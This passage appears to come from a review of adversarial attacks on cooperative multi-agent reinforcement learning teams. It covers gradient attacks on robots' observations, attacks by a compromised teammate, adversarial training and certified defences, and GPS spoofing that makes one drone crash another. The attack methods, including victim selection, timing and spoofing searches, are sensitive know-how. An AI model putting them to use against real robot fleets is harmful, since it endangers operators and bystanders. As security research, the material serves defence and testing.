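$$\tilde{o} = o + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_o J(o)\big)$$

Here $J$ is a loss that rises as the policy becomes less likely to take its normal action. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every input moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases $J$.

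The slope may change along the way. The multi-step attack, projected gradient descent, therefore takes several small steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$o^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}\Big(o^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_o J(o^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

The clip function keeps each input within the budget and the range of valid values. With a different loss, the attacker can aim for one particular wrong action instead of any wrong action.

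Both attacks need the policy's gradients, but a black-box attacker can use those of an imitation instead, as the bit-flipping interceptor did.

### Which robot, which action, which moment?

In a team, the attacker has to find a mistake that lowers the shared reward. *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, gives the number of options as $2^L \times N$ for an attacker who picks one of $N$ robots and decides at each of $L$ steps whether to attack. For four robots and 20 steps, that is over four million, not counting the choice of wrong actions.

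*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes the first published attack of this kind on a cooperative team. The team was five StarCraft II units trained with QMIX, a method that combines the members' ratings of their own actions into an estimate of the team's reward. The attacker could alter the observations of one unit, always the same one.

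QMIX's estimate does not reliably identify the most harmful action, because it assumes that every member takes its highest-rated action. In the first step, which is black-box, the attacker instead treats the other four units as part of the environment and uses reinforcement learning to train a policy for the victim to minimize the team's reward. In the second step, which is white-box, the attacker alters the victim's observation until the victim's real policy selects the same action as the harmful policy.

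The second step was difficult because changing one input often raised or lowered the ratings of all the actions together. For instance, a unit in poor health can expect less reward whatever it does. Lin and colleagues therefore changed two inputs at a time, looking for pairs that raised the rating of the target action and lowered the others. They also penalised the harmful policy for recommending actions that the victim rated far below its favourite, since it was hard to make the victim choose them.

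Falsifying one team member's observations cut the team's reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from about 99% to zero. On average, the changes to the victim's observations added up to 8.3 across 96 inputs that each ranged from −1 to 1. Deceiving the victim reduced the reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as controlling it directly (10.65). The victim typically walked away from its team, hid until the others were nearly beaten, and then approached the enemy and died.

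These results are also partly due to the team's fragility. When the victim acted at random, the team won only 3.4% of its games and its reward fell to 11.1. Most of the damage came from losing one useful unit out of five, and the carefully chosen actions added less than two points.

*Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) lets the attacker choose new victims at every step. The attacker starts with 400 random plans, each listing the victims and a wrong action for each one, then repeatedly combines plans and keeps those with a lower predicted team reward. The network that predicts the reward was trained on games in which the team sometimes acted at random, so its data include the effects of mistakes. A one-step gradient attack then alters the victims' observations, changing each input by at most 0.1, to try to bring about the chosen actions.

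The table shows how often two teams trained with QMIX won. Each figure comes from 32 games, so one game changes it by about three percentage points.

| Team | Victims at a time | No attack | Random noise | Gradient attack, random victims | Gradient attack, chosen victims and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight identical units | 1 | 97% | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| Eight identical units | 2 | 97% | 90% | 42% | 29% |
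| Three of one type, five of another | 1 | 90% | 94% | 65% | 32% |
| Three of one type, five of another | 2 | 90% | 94% | 13% | 0% |

Random noise had almost no effect, as expected from the calculation with 100 inputs. The choice of victim mattered much more in the mixed team. If all the units do the same job, choosing one at random is often nearly as effective as selecting it carefully.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* replaces the search with a learned policy that selects one victim and one wrong action at each step. In a battle of 27 units against 30, this attack cut the team's win rate from 94% to 28%. An older attack that perturbed all 27 units cut it only slightly further, to 23%. With eight identical units, the team won no games under the learned attack and 32% under Lin's method with a fixed victim.

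An attacker that targets one robot at a time must still be able to falsify every team member's observations, because any of them could be the next victim. This black-box attacker also has to learn by attacking the team many times, and while learning it sees the state of the whole game and the reward.

### A thousand observations, or none

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) removes most of these requirements. Its attacker sees only the robots' observations, not their actions, rewards or policies, and tries to make the robots disagree about the world. For example, A and D both need to know where C is. If the attacker moves C slightly north in A's observation and slightly south in D's, each observation is plausible on its own, but the two robots plan around different positions.

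The attacker first records observations and trains a network $f$ to predict each robot's observation $o_i$ from those of all the others, $o_{-i}$. The network's average error over $n$ robots is

$$J = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \big(f(o_{-i}) - o_i\big)^2$$

The error is low when the observations fit together. The attacker uses projected gradient descent to find small changes that make the error as high as possible. Andam and colleagues call this the Align attack.

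They also tested an attacker who has no data at all and adds a fixed pattern to each robot's inputs. For three robots with four inputs each, the patterns could be:

- $(+\epsilon, +\epsilon, +\epsilon, +\epsilon)$
- $(+\epsilon, -\epsilon, +\epsilon, -\epsilon)$
- $(+\epsilon, +\epsilon, -\epsilon, -\epsilon)$

Any two of these patterns agree on half the inputs and disagree on the other half, so they are orthogonal. The rows of a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1, provide such patterns for larger teams.

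The researchers tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which robots gather food on a grid, six in a simulated warehouse and six StarCraft battles. Recording 1,000 time steps worked as well as recording 100,000, whereas some earlier attacks had needed millions of samples. A single gradient step was enough for good results. Both attacks did well in the warehouse, where four robots fetched shelves. The fixed patterns did slightly more damage there than the Align attack when the robots could see only the cells next to them, presumably because their observations then had little in common for the network to learn. But in three of the StarCraft battles, the patterns were hardly better than random noise.

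Andam and colleagues argue that delaying the team may be enough for an attacker. In one foraging task, the robots took up to 285% longer with a very large budget of 0.75 per input, and 6% longer with a budget of 0.1.

This attacker knows very little, but in the main experiments it altered the observations of every robot at every step. The Align attack still generally worked when it targeted only half of the team, but an intruder with that much access to a real fleet would probably have easier ways to stop it.

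### Misleading teammates by moving

An attacker who controls one robot can change what the others observe without tampering with their sensors. For example, if the attacker stops robot C in front of a free cell, robot D's lidar correctly detects C as an obstacle.

In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments with teams of two or three robots. The attacker replaced some of the compromised robot's actions, while its teammates kept their original policies. The researchers compared four strategies: acting wrongly at random moments, attacking only when the robot's policy strongly favoured one action, choosing the actions that would most change the teammates' behaviour, and learning to minimise the team's reward.

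When the attacker replaced every action, the second strategy reduced the team's reward by 33% in a navigation task, by up to 86.6% in a task where two robots had to hide their target from an opponent, and by up to 89.6% in StarCraft. The results were similar in the black-box version, where the attacker had to infer the policies from recorded behaviour.

The 33% drop in reward understates the damage. In the navigation task, where three robots had to cover three landmarks, the average number covered fell from 1.61 to 0.56, a drop of 65%. As with the message attacks, the percentage change in reward depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale.

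It is less clear how much of this damage came from misleading teammates. A team of three that loses a member does worse even if nobody is deceived. When the attacker replaced every action, random behaviour left 0.50 landmarks covered, fewer than the 0.56 left by the timed attack. But when the attacker replaced only a quarter of the actions, random changes left 1.31 landmarks covered, while actions chosen for their effect on teammates left 1.01. In one episode, the compromised robot left its landmark just before a teammate arrived at another, and the teammate spent the rest of the episode standing between two empty landmarks.

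Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, designed an attack specifically to mislead teammates. A common measure of influence is mutual information, which can be written as

$$I(a_C;\, a_D) = H(a_D) - H(a_D \mid a_C)$$

where $a_C$ is the compromised robot's action, $a_D$ is a teammate's next action, and $H$ measures uncertainty. (All the terms also depend on the current state and the other robots' actions.) The measure is high if knowing C's action makes D's easier to predict. But C can achieve that by adapting to D, without influencing D at all. Because D's policy is frozen and C's is still learning, adapting is the easier option, so Li and colleagues dropped the second term.

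The remaining part rewards C for making D less predictable, which may do no harm. A second network is therefore trained to pick, for each teammate, the action that would hurt the team most in the long run. C earns extra reward when its teammates become more likely to take those actions. The second network is needed only in training, and during the attack C acts on its own observations.

The researchers tested the attack on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. They compromised one of the ten. Over ten runs per method, the new attack kept the robots significantly further apart than four earlier attacks did. Photographs of the final positions show that under the earlier attacks, the compromised robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Only one honest robot joined the compromised one under the new attack, and the other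 eight still gathered.

That effect is modest compared with what happens under plain averaging, where one robot that stays put eventually draws all the others to it. Still, this is one of the few tests of such an attack on physical robots. In simulation, the attack was more effective than competing attacks in 10 of 12 tasks. In a StarCraft battle of ten units against eleven, the victims arrived in two groups and shot at different enemies instead of concentrating on one.

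### Could a real sensor attack make these changes?

Li and colleagues chose to attack through movement partly because they consider observation attacks impractical. Liu and colleagues make the same objection, noting that a pedestrian, for example, can't add noise to selected pixels in a car's camera image or make a building disappear.

An attacker inside the robot's software could falsify its observations, for instance by publishing false readings over unsecured ROS 2. But publishing false movement commands is a simpler way to make a robot misbehave. Falsifying observations makes more sense for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, or who can reach only the sensor.

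The usual budget is too permissive in some ways for an attacker outside the software. In the StarCraft tasks, a unit's observation includes another unit's distance as well as its relative position in two directions. Suppose the true position is (0.3, 0.4), at a distance of 0.5. With a budget of 0.1 per reading, the attacker may report (0.2, 0.3) and a distance of 0.6, although that position is only 0.36 away. No real object could produce these readings together, and a robot could detect the contradiction by calculating the distance from the reported position. Some inputs can also take only certain values. Lin and colleagues found that leaving those inputs unchanged made no major difference to their attack, but the remaining inputs could still contradict each other.

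In other ways the budget is too strict. If D's input is 1 for an occupied cell and 0 for a free one, spoofing the lidar to hide C changes the input by 1, ten times what a budget of 0.1 allows. The effect of a 0.1 budget also depends on how the input is scaled. The attacker can move C by two metres if an input of 1 stands for 20 metres, but by only ten centimetres if it stands for one metre. Two studies with the same $\epsilon$ may therefore be testing very different attackers.

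*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* suggests that an attacker could perturb observations by sticking a patch on a robot's camera. That attack is realistic, but a patch stays on one camera, whereas the simulated attacker in the paper's experiments calculates a new perturbation at every step and can switch to another robot each time.

The objection applies to the experiments more than to the model. Instead of a box, a designer could define the set $B(s)$ as the errors that a particular attack on a camera or satellite receiver can produce, and the equation for the policy's value would still hold. Researchers mostly use boxes because gradient attacks work easily with them.

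Box attacks are still useful for finding weaknesses in a policy before deployment, but they don't predict how well it will perform under ordinary sensor noise, which barely affected the robot teams in Zhou and Liu's paper. A policy that withstands changes of 0.1 also may not withstand a lidar that misses a whole robot.

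## Does training against one attack protect a team against others?

Developers can prepare a policy for falsified observations by including them in its training, a method called adversarial training. This often works well against the attack used in training, but simulated teams have lost much of that protection when facing a different kind of attack.

### Four robots on a small grid

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, tested adversarial training on a task similar to sharing a warehouse aisle. Four simulated robots had 64 steps to reach separate goals on an 8 by 8 grid with a few obstacles. Each robot saw only the 5 by 5 window of cells around it, encoded as 75 zeros and ones in three layers that marked obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. All four robots used the same policy, which chose between waiting and moving in one of four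 directions.

Ahmed tested 21 attack settings. Ten used one-step or multi-step white-box gradient attacks, which altered every robot's inputs at every time step to make it abandon its normal action. The other eleven added random sensor errors. Without an attack, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals, compared with 2.5% (three of 120) in the worst setting.

One wrong step can cause a jam because two robots can't occupy the same cell. If an attack makes robot C turn into the cell that D is about to enter, D has to wait, and so does any robot behind D. C may then be unable to back out. The shared policy makes this worse because an alteration that misleads one robot will mislead any other in the same situation. In one episode under attack, the robots moved erratically and only one of the four reached its goal. But the attacker altered all four robots' inputs, so the experiment doesn't separate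 the damage that spread between robots from that done to each one directly.

The 2.5% is also far from typical, since the unprotected robots succeeded 73.3% of the time on average across the 21 settings. Ahmed attributes the worst result to a one-step attack with a budget of 0.20 per input. A ten-step attack is usually at least as strong, yet 72.5% of the robots reached their goals under one with the same budget, even though Ahmed ran it from five random starting points and counted the worst result. This may be because both attacks try only to change the robots' actions, and some changes stop the team while others only delay it.

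### Training on attacked observations

The unprotected policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that repeatedly makes small changes to a policy to favour actions that turned out better than expected. Ahmed kept the method and the network but changed the reward used in training, so the protected robots need no extra computation when they operate.

Ahmed replaced about 30% of the observations in each batch of training data with attacked ones. The attacks targeted a frozen copy of the unprotected policy. In early trials, they had targeted the policy being trained, which almost stopped exploring within a few rounds and nearly always chose the same action in a given situation.

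Ahmed also added a penalty from Zhang and colleagues' work on the state-adversarial decision process. It is large if some small change to an observation would alter the robot's choice of action:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $o$ is the true observation, and $\delta$ changes each input by at most 0.15. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a robot normally has a 90% chance of driving on and a 10% chance of waiting. If the worst $\delta$ changes these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. If it changes them to 50% and 50%, the divergence is about 0.37.

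The bar over the first $\pi$ means training treats the robot's response to the true observation as fixed. The penalty therefore pulls the response under attack towards the normal one. Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly is too slow, so Ahmed approximated it with five gradient steps. The penalty was off for the first 5% of training and reached full strength after 20%, which gave the robots time to learn the task first.

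A smoothness term that needs less computation makes the same comparison for a random change of up to 0.08 per input. It discourages policies that react strongly to ordinary small errors as well as to the worst one.

The last part of the recipe is choosing which version of the policy to keep. Ahmed regularly tested the policy under one-step and multi-step attacks with budgets of 0.10 and 0.20, and kept the version with the highest average success. The version that succeeded most often without attacks was usually an early and more fragile one.

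With this training, success in the worst setting rose from 2.5% to 59.2%. Without an attack, 96.7% of robots succeeded, one more in every 120 than before.

### A certificate for a different policy

Ahmed then trained the policy further with a term based on randomised smoothing, a method that can prove that small changes won't alter a decision. A smoothed policy makes many copies of an observation, adds random noise to each, and takes the action that the original policy chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning action has probability $p_A$, no change to the observation smaller than

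$$R(o) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can make another action win. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.10$ and a winning action chosen 95% of the time, this certified radius is about 0.16.

The new term penalises the policy when its first-choice action is too close to its second choice. The term's weight had to stay small because the policy can satisfy it most easily by becoming completely certain of every action, and it then stops exploring. Ahmed ran this extra training three times. Success rates in the worst setting were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, an average of 77.5%. All three runs started from the same protected policy, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the whole training were repeated.

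| Training | No attack | Average of 21 settings | Worst setting | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial, then further training with the radius term | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adversarial, then a separate smoothed copy | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The radius term was meant to increase the average radius, which rose only from 0.139 to 0.141, so the improvement may have another cause. The further training also used more attacked observations and a stronger incentive to explore, and the comparison included no policy with these changes but without the radius term.

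The certificate covers the vote over noisy copies, so it doesn't apply to the deployed robots, which act on a single observation without a vote. Adding the vote would make the certificate apply, but it reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65%.

Even with the vote, the certificate would cover only very small attacks. The radius limits the combined size of all the changes, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. An attacker who changes all 75 inputs by $\epsilon$ makes a combined change of $\sqrt{75}\,\epsilon$, about $8.7\epsilon$. A radius of 0.141 therefore covers this attack only up to an $\epsilon$ of about 0.016, less than a tenth of the 0.20 budget.

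The last row of the table shows a further limit of certificates, which guarantee that an action stays the same but not that it is good. Ahmed trained a copy of the protected policy for the largest possible radius, using situations that the original had encountered. The copy soon got into situations that the original had never encountered, and only 57.5% of its robots reached their goals even without an attack.

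A robot could also defend against these gradient attacks much more simply, by rounding its inputs. Unaltered inputs are always exactly 0 or 1, so rounding would undo any change smaller than 0.5. Ahmed deliberately put nothing between the sensor and the policy, but a real perception system may output probabilities, which would lose information if rounded. Rounding also wouldn't restore a robot that a spoofed lidar had hidden completely, though only the random errors in Ahmed's tests included changes that large.

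Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting*, used a similar penalty for a central policy that directed three simulated flying robots collecting data from sensors on the ground. Under the stronger of two adversarial disturbances, the mission took 18.84 time units with the penalty and 19.76 without it. With no disturbance, the penalty barely lengthened the mission (18.15 against 18.08). The gain under disturbance is small compared with the variation between runs, but the disturbance did little damage even without the penalty.

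### Comparing 13 disturbances

All of Ahmed's tests altered observations, but an attacker might instead change the robots' actions or focus on a single robot. In 2025, Li and colleagues studied how performance under one disturbance relates to performance under others.

The researchers trained teams on 18 simulated tasks involving robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic and power grids. For each task, they tried 34 configurations of the learning algorithm and trained five teams with each, for a total of 3,060 teams. They tested each team once without a disturbance, then measured its robustness and its resilience under each of 13 disturbances. These 27 evaluations per team make up the 82,620 experiments they report.

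Teams that cooperated better in normal conditions were generally more robust to mild disturbances. This link weakened as disturbances did more damage, so normal performance is least useful for predicting how a team will handle the most damaging attacks. Across the types of disturbance, the correlation between severity and the weakening of the link was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

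Li and colleagues then checked whether the teams most robust to one disturbance were also the most robust to another. Robustness to false observations was only weakly related to robustness to altered actions or to changes in the environment, such as more obstacles. Robustness to one disturbance was more closely related to robustness to others of the same kind. Robustness to an attack on one robot also predicted little about robustness to an attack on all of them.

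The paper concludes that robustness doesn't generalise across these cases, but the teams in the main comparison had trained without any attack. The result shows that testing a team under one disturbance is a poor substitute for testing it under another. It doesn't directly show how a team trained against one disturbance handles others. The comparison between attacks on one robot and attacks on all robots also varies the attack budget, which was generally larger for attacks on a single robot.

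Training may protect a team against only some kinds of attack, depending on the algorithm. Teams trained with MADDPG, which adds noise to the robots' actions throughout training, coped better with altered actions, while teams trained with MAPPO or HAPPO coped better with false observations.

Ordinary training settings had large effects too. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by about 35% on average, without any special defence. When Li and colleagues applied these settings to ERNIE, an existing defence that penalises unstable policies, its robustness rose by about 66%. A new defence can therefore look better than an old one only because its developers tuned it more carefully.

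Two of their findings are relevant to Ahmed's recipe. Robustness improved by 13.6% on average when they kept the version of a policy that performed best in a combined test of cooperation, robustness and resilience. This supports choosing a version by its performance under attack. Sharing one policy among all robots often reduced robustness, but it helped when the robots had similar jobs, as Ahmed's did.

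### Teams trained for one attack and tested on another

In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained StarCraft II teams against different attacks and then tested every team against all of them. Teams trained against gradient attacks on observations, or against harmful changes to actions, often did well against the attack they had trained against, but their win rates dropped sharply under a new attack designed to stop teammates from coordinating.

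The new attack divides the team into two groups and tries to reduce the influence of one on the other. Lee and colleagues measure that influence with mutual information:

$$I(o_1, a_1;\, a_2) = I(o_1;\, a_2 \mid a_1) + I(a_1;\, a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the groups' actions and $o_1$ is what the first group observes next. All the terms also depend on the team's history. The first term on the right is high if the first group can see the effects of the second group's actions. The second is high if the groups' actions are closely matched.

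The attacker reduces the first term by setting the most informative inputs to zero. In an eight-unit battle, these were mostly the inputs that showed the other group, so the attack hid teammates from each other. The attacker reduces the second term by sometimes replacing a group's actions with those least connected to the other group's actions. In the battles Lee and colleagues examined, this usually meant retreating.

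This differs from a gradient attack in size as well as purpose. Ahmed's attacker changes many inputs slightly, whereas this one erases a teammate.

Lee and colleagues then trained teams against the new attack. These teams generally did better than the others under all the attacks tested, and also did better when the researchers disabled one of their units. Leaving out either the observation attack or the action attack during training substantially reduced this benefit.

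The type of observation attack mattered as well. In three versions of the training, the attacker altered the same inputs in different ways, and the researchers then disabled one unit at random:

| What the attacker did to the selected inputs in training | Wins, eight identical units | Wins, mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Set them to zero | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Added random noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Made gradient-based changes | 38.5% | 77.6% |

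Training against the most carefully calculated changes to inputs gave the worst result for the identical units. Lee and colleagues suggest that the altered inputs can still contain information about teammates, so the team never has to learn to manage without it.

These results are good evidence that protection can fail to transfer, since one counterexample is enough to show that. They are weaker evidence that the new training protects against attacks in general, because the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence and tested only a handful of other attacks. They also had to limit how many units the attacker could target in training, because in one battle a stronger attack kept the team from learning a good policy.

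### Attacks that combine several methods

An attacker can also exploit how a team responds to an attack. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker first changes one robot's action and then targets the teammates most likely to help it. To find them, it estimates whose ratings of their own actions would change most in response to the first attack. It also predicts the next 20 or so steps of the game so that it can start this sequence of attacks when it would do the most damage.

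Existing defences trained teams against attacks on one member at a time, and those teams were highly vulnerable to this sequence. The researchers therefore trained teams against the sequence itself. A year later, teams trained this way were among those that failed under the same research group's interaction-breaking attack.

Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that this problem extends to an attacker who uses AI to coordinate false observations, delayed or altered messages, and misleading feedback about the results of actions. Such an attacker makes each change small enough to seem plausible to the robot that receives it, and times the changes for when the team depends most on agreement, such as when robots replan routes or hand over tasks.

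For example, suppose robots C and D are deciding which enters the aisle first. The attacker makes C's distance to the entrance look slightly shorter and delays D's message that it has already started. Either error alone might only delay the robots by a few seconds, but together they could send both robots in. Each robot would have followed its policy correctly, and testing one robot at a time would reveal nothing wrong.

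Imani and Lan's main premise is that decentralised teams tolerate errors because independent errors tend to cancel out. An attacker can instead choose errors that reinforce each other. They conclude that developers should test whether the whole team stays safe, and that testing against a fixed list of attacks isn't enough because attackers adapt to defences.

The paper includes no experiments to test this argument, but other work supports parts of it. Lee, Kang and colleagues showed that a joint attack on observations and actions can defeat teams trained against simpler attacks, and the Wolfpack attack used timing effectively. Xue and colleagues' message filter failed once the attacker adapted to it. None of these experiments combined false observations, altered messages and careful timing, so they don't show how much worse that combination would be. The combination would also require more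 access than any one of its parts.

### Finding states in which a team is likely to fail

Testing every combination of attacks is impossible, so it would help to know the states in which a team is already fragile. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes a way to find these states without attacking the team. The method applies to robots that estimate the future reward of each action, known as its Q-value. Teammates trained on a shared reward should expect roughly the same total, so a large difference between their estimates may be a warning sign.

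The method adds up the disagreements between all pairs of robots:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Big| \max_a Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j, a) \Big|$$

A tester calculates $D$ for a possible starting state and runs the test only if $D$ is above a threshold, usually set so that about one starting state in ten qualifies. Calculating $D$ takes one pass through each robot's network, which is much less computation than simulating a whole episode.

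An episode counted as a failure if its reward was as low as the worst 5% in random testing. In a version of the speaker-listener task where each robot had its own network, a search algorithm that looked for bad starting positions found failures in 10.8% of episodes. Adding the disagreement filter raised this to 22.7%, or 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes. Random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes.

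The filter helped in most of the configurations tested. With three robots that shared one network and had to cover three landmarks, it made the search less effective, reducing the failure rate from 20.7% to 5.9%. But it made almost no difference in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies. Between 63% and 85% of the failures in that game occurred in episodes with no large disagreement.

Robots can also disagree for good reasons. If robot C sees a blocked aisle and robot D doesn't, C should expect a lower reward than D does. A low reward doesn't prove that coordination failed, because one robot may have acted badly. In a two-robot task with separate networks, robots collided in 47.6% of the failures but also in 21.7% of the other episodes.

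Developers can use the disagreement measure to decide which situations to test under attack. An attacker with access to the robots' networks could also use it, by waiting for a state in which the team is likely to fail anyway. Gross and colleagues tested only teams that were not under attack, so they did not measure how much damage this timing would add.

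## How does a deceived camera or satellite receiver mislead the other robots?

If an attacker deceives one robot's camera or satellite receiver, the robot shares a false position or detection with its teammates, which can mislead them even when their own sensors work properly. The message comes from a real team member, nobody has altered it on the way, and the sender itself uses the same false value to steer.

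### Two drones and one landmark

*Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) traced such an error on real hardware. Two small Tello drones flew in a laboratory, each with a camera and a neural network trained to find a wheeled robot on the floor. Each drone calculated its position relative to the wheeled robot, sent the result to the other over Wi-Fi, and steered to stay 0.9 metres from it.

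The network draws a box around the wheeled robot, and the software calculates the distance $z$ from the width of the box:

$$z \approx f\,\frac{W}{w}$$

Here $f$ is the camera's focal length, $W$ is the object's true width, and $w$ is the width of the box in the image. If an attack makes the box 25% too wide, an object 2.5 metres away seems to be 2 metres away. The deceived drone reports a position that is half a metre off, an error called mislocalisation, and both drones then move to correct a spacing that was already right. An attack can also cause misclassification. In the experiments, the deceived drone's network sometimes labelled the wheeled robot as an airplane, which left that drone with no position measurement.

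Each drone combined its measurements with a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the robot's position from its last position and velocity, then corrects the prediction:

$$\hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_k^- + \bar\beta_k K_k \big(y_k - \hat{x}_k^-\big)$$

In this simplified form, $\hat{x}_k^-$ is the predicted position, $y_k$ is the position measured by the camera, and $K_k$ is the weight given to the measurement. The factor $\bar\beta_k$ is 1 if the network found the landmark and 0 if it didn't. When the factor is 0, the drone estimates its position from velocity alone and the filter's uncertainty grows. If the network returns several bounding boxes, the filter rejects those too far from its prediction and uses the closest of the rest.

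Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani also calculate how much information the missing measurements cost. Their measure compares the observability of the drone's motion (how well the data determine its position and velocity) with and without the attack. For motion along one axis, their definition works out as

$$Q = \frac{\sum_k \big[1 + \bar\beta_k(1 + t_k^2)\big]}{\sum_k \big[2 + t_k^2\big]}$$

where $t_k$ is the time since the start of the period, in seconds. $Q$ is 1 if the camera never misses the landmark. It doesn't fall to zero when the camera always misses it, because the drone still measures its velocity. Over ten readings taken 35 milliseconds apart, $Q$ is about 0.49 even if all ten position measurements are missing. It is useful for comparing attacks, but a value well above zero doesn't mean that the drone can still locate itself.

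The researchers ran 16 experiments, including these:

| Attack on one drone | Error in relative position (m) | Total uncertainty in the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 41 |
| Landmark missed 80% of the time | 0.10 | 232 |
| Landmark missed 95% of the time | 0.62 | 1,985 |
| Ten false boxes, shifted by 15% | 0.12 | 40 |
| Ten false boxes, shifted by 30% | 0.20 | 44 |
| Ten false boxes, shifted by 45% | 0.25 | 46 |
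| Ten false boxes, shifted by 75% | 0.21 | 46 |

The drones coped well with missing measurements until almost none were left, and the filter's uncertainty rose long before the error did. False boxes are more dangerous because they at least doubled the error while barely changing the uncertainty, so neither drone had any sign that the position was unreliable. In the run with boxes shifted by 30%, the filter picked a wrong box after about 11 seconds and the pair drifted well off course. The extra boxes also slowed the average control cycle from 35 to 41 milliseconds.

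Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani conclude that the filter greatly reduced the damage, but they did no runs without it, so the experiments don't show how much it helped. They inserted the false boxes and labels by hand instead of altering the images. A motion-capture system supplied the velocity data, which on an ordinary drone would come partly from the camera under attack.

### Spoofing one drone so that another crashes

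Most drones flying outdoors get their position from satellites. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so an attacker can transmit a stronger false signal that the receiver locks onto. An error of a few metres is usually harmless for a single drone, but in a swarm the other drones also steer by the false position.

Many swarm controllers add up several velocities for each drone, such as one towards the destination, one away from obstacles and neighbours, and one back towards the group. Suppose drone 5 is passing to the right of an obstacle. The avoidance rule moves it right at 1 metre per second, and the group rule pulls it left, towards drone 4, by 0.1 metres per second for every extra metre between them. If spoofing makes drone 4 seem 10 metres further left, the pull also reaches 1 metre per second. The two velocities cancel out, and drone 5 flies straight at the obstacle even though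 its own sensors are working correctly.

These rules can cause crashes even without false data. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) tested four swarm algorithms for 24 hours each by sending intruding drones close to simulated swarms of 4 to 15 drones. It found 42 flaws, all of which the developers confirmed. In one algorithm, a drone that had fallen far behind flew into a wall because the pull to rejoin the group was stronger than the push away from the wall. In another, drones reacted so strongly to the intruder that they hit each other. Capping the forces in the first algorithm prevented the crash, but the swarm then often got stuck and needed a further fix.

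*SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) added satellite spoofing. The program searches for a drone to spoof, a direction and a time that will make a different drone hit an obstacle. The simulated swarms flew about 230 metres past one obstacle and never crashed without an attack. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) improved the search and applied it to two swarm algorithms, Vicsek and Olfati-Saber. The table shows the percentage of the 100 missions in each setting for which the program found a successful attack.

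| Drones | False offset | Vicsek, 2023 search | Vicsek, 2026 search | Olfati-Saber, 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 21% | 28% | 61% |
| 10 | 5 m | 36% | 42% | 87% |
| 15 | 5 m | 54% | 83% | 97% |
| 5 | 10 m | 49% | 49% | 75% |
| 10 | 10 m | 59% | 65% | 99% |
| 15 | 10 m | 74% | 94% | 100% |

Larger swarms were more vulnerable because they fly more densely, so at least one drone usually passes close to the obstacle. In the 2023 tests, a drone came within 4 metres of the obstacle in 20% of missions with five drones and 98% of missions with fifteen.

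The Olfati-Saber algorithm was more vulnerable than the Vicsek algorithm, even though it puts avoiding collisions ahead of staying together and Vicsek does the reverse. Olfati-Saber drones may stop in front of an obstacle. In one case, spoofing drew a drone off course and it stopped there, hemmed in by its neighbours, until another drone hit it. On average, 1.15 seconds of spoofing was enough to cause a collision with Olfati-Saber, compared with 8 seconds for Vicsek.

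The program could try many attacks on each simulated mission, so these percentages are not the chance that a single attempt will succeed. An attack fails if the spoofing is too short, because the victim still passes the obstacle on its original side, or too long, because the victim passes safely on the other side. When no spoofing and maximum spoofing send the victim past on opposite sides, the 2026 program repeatedly halves the range of durations in between until it finds one that causes a crash. In the 2023 tests with five drones and a 10-metre offset, choosing the drones and times at random worked in 8% of missions, against 49% for the guided search. A real attacker would have to get the timing right at the first attempt, in wind that the simulations left out, and would need to know the route, the obstacle's position and the swarm's algorithm.

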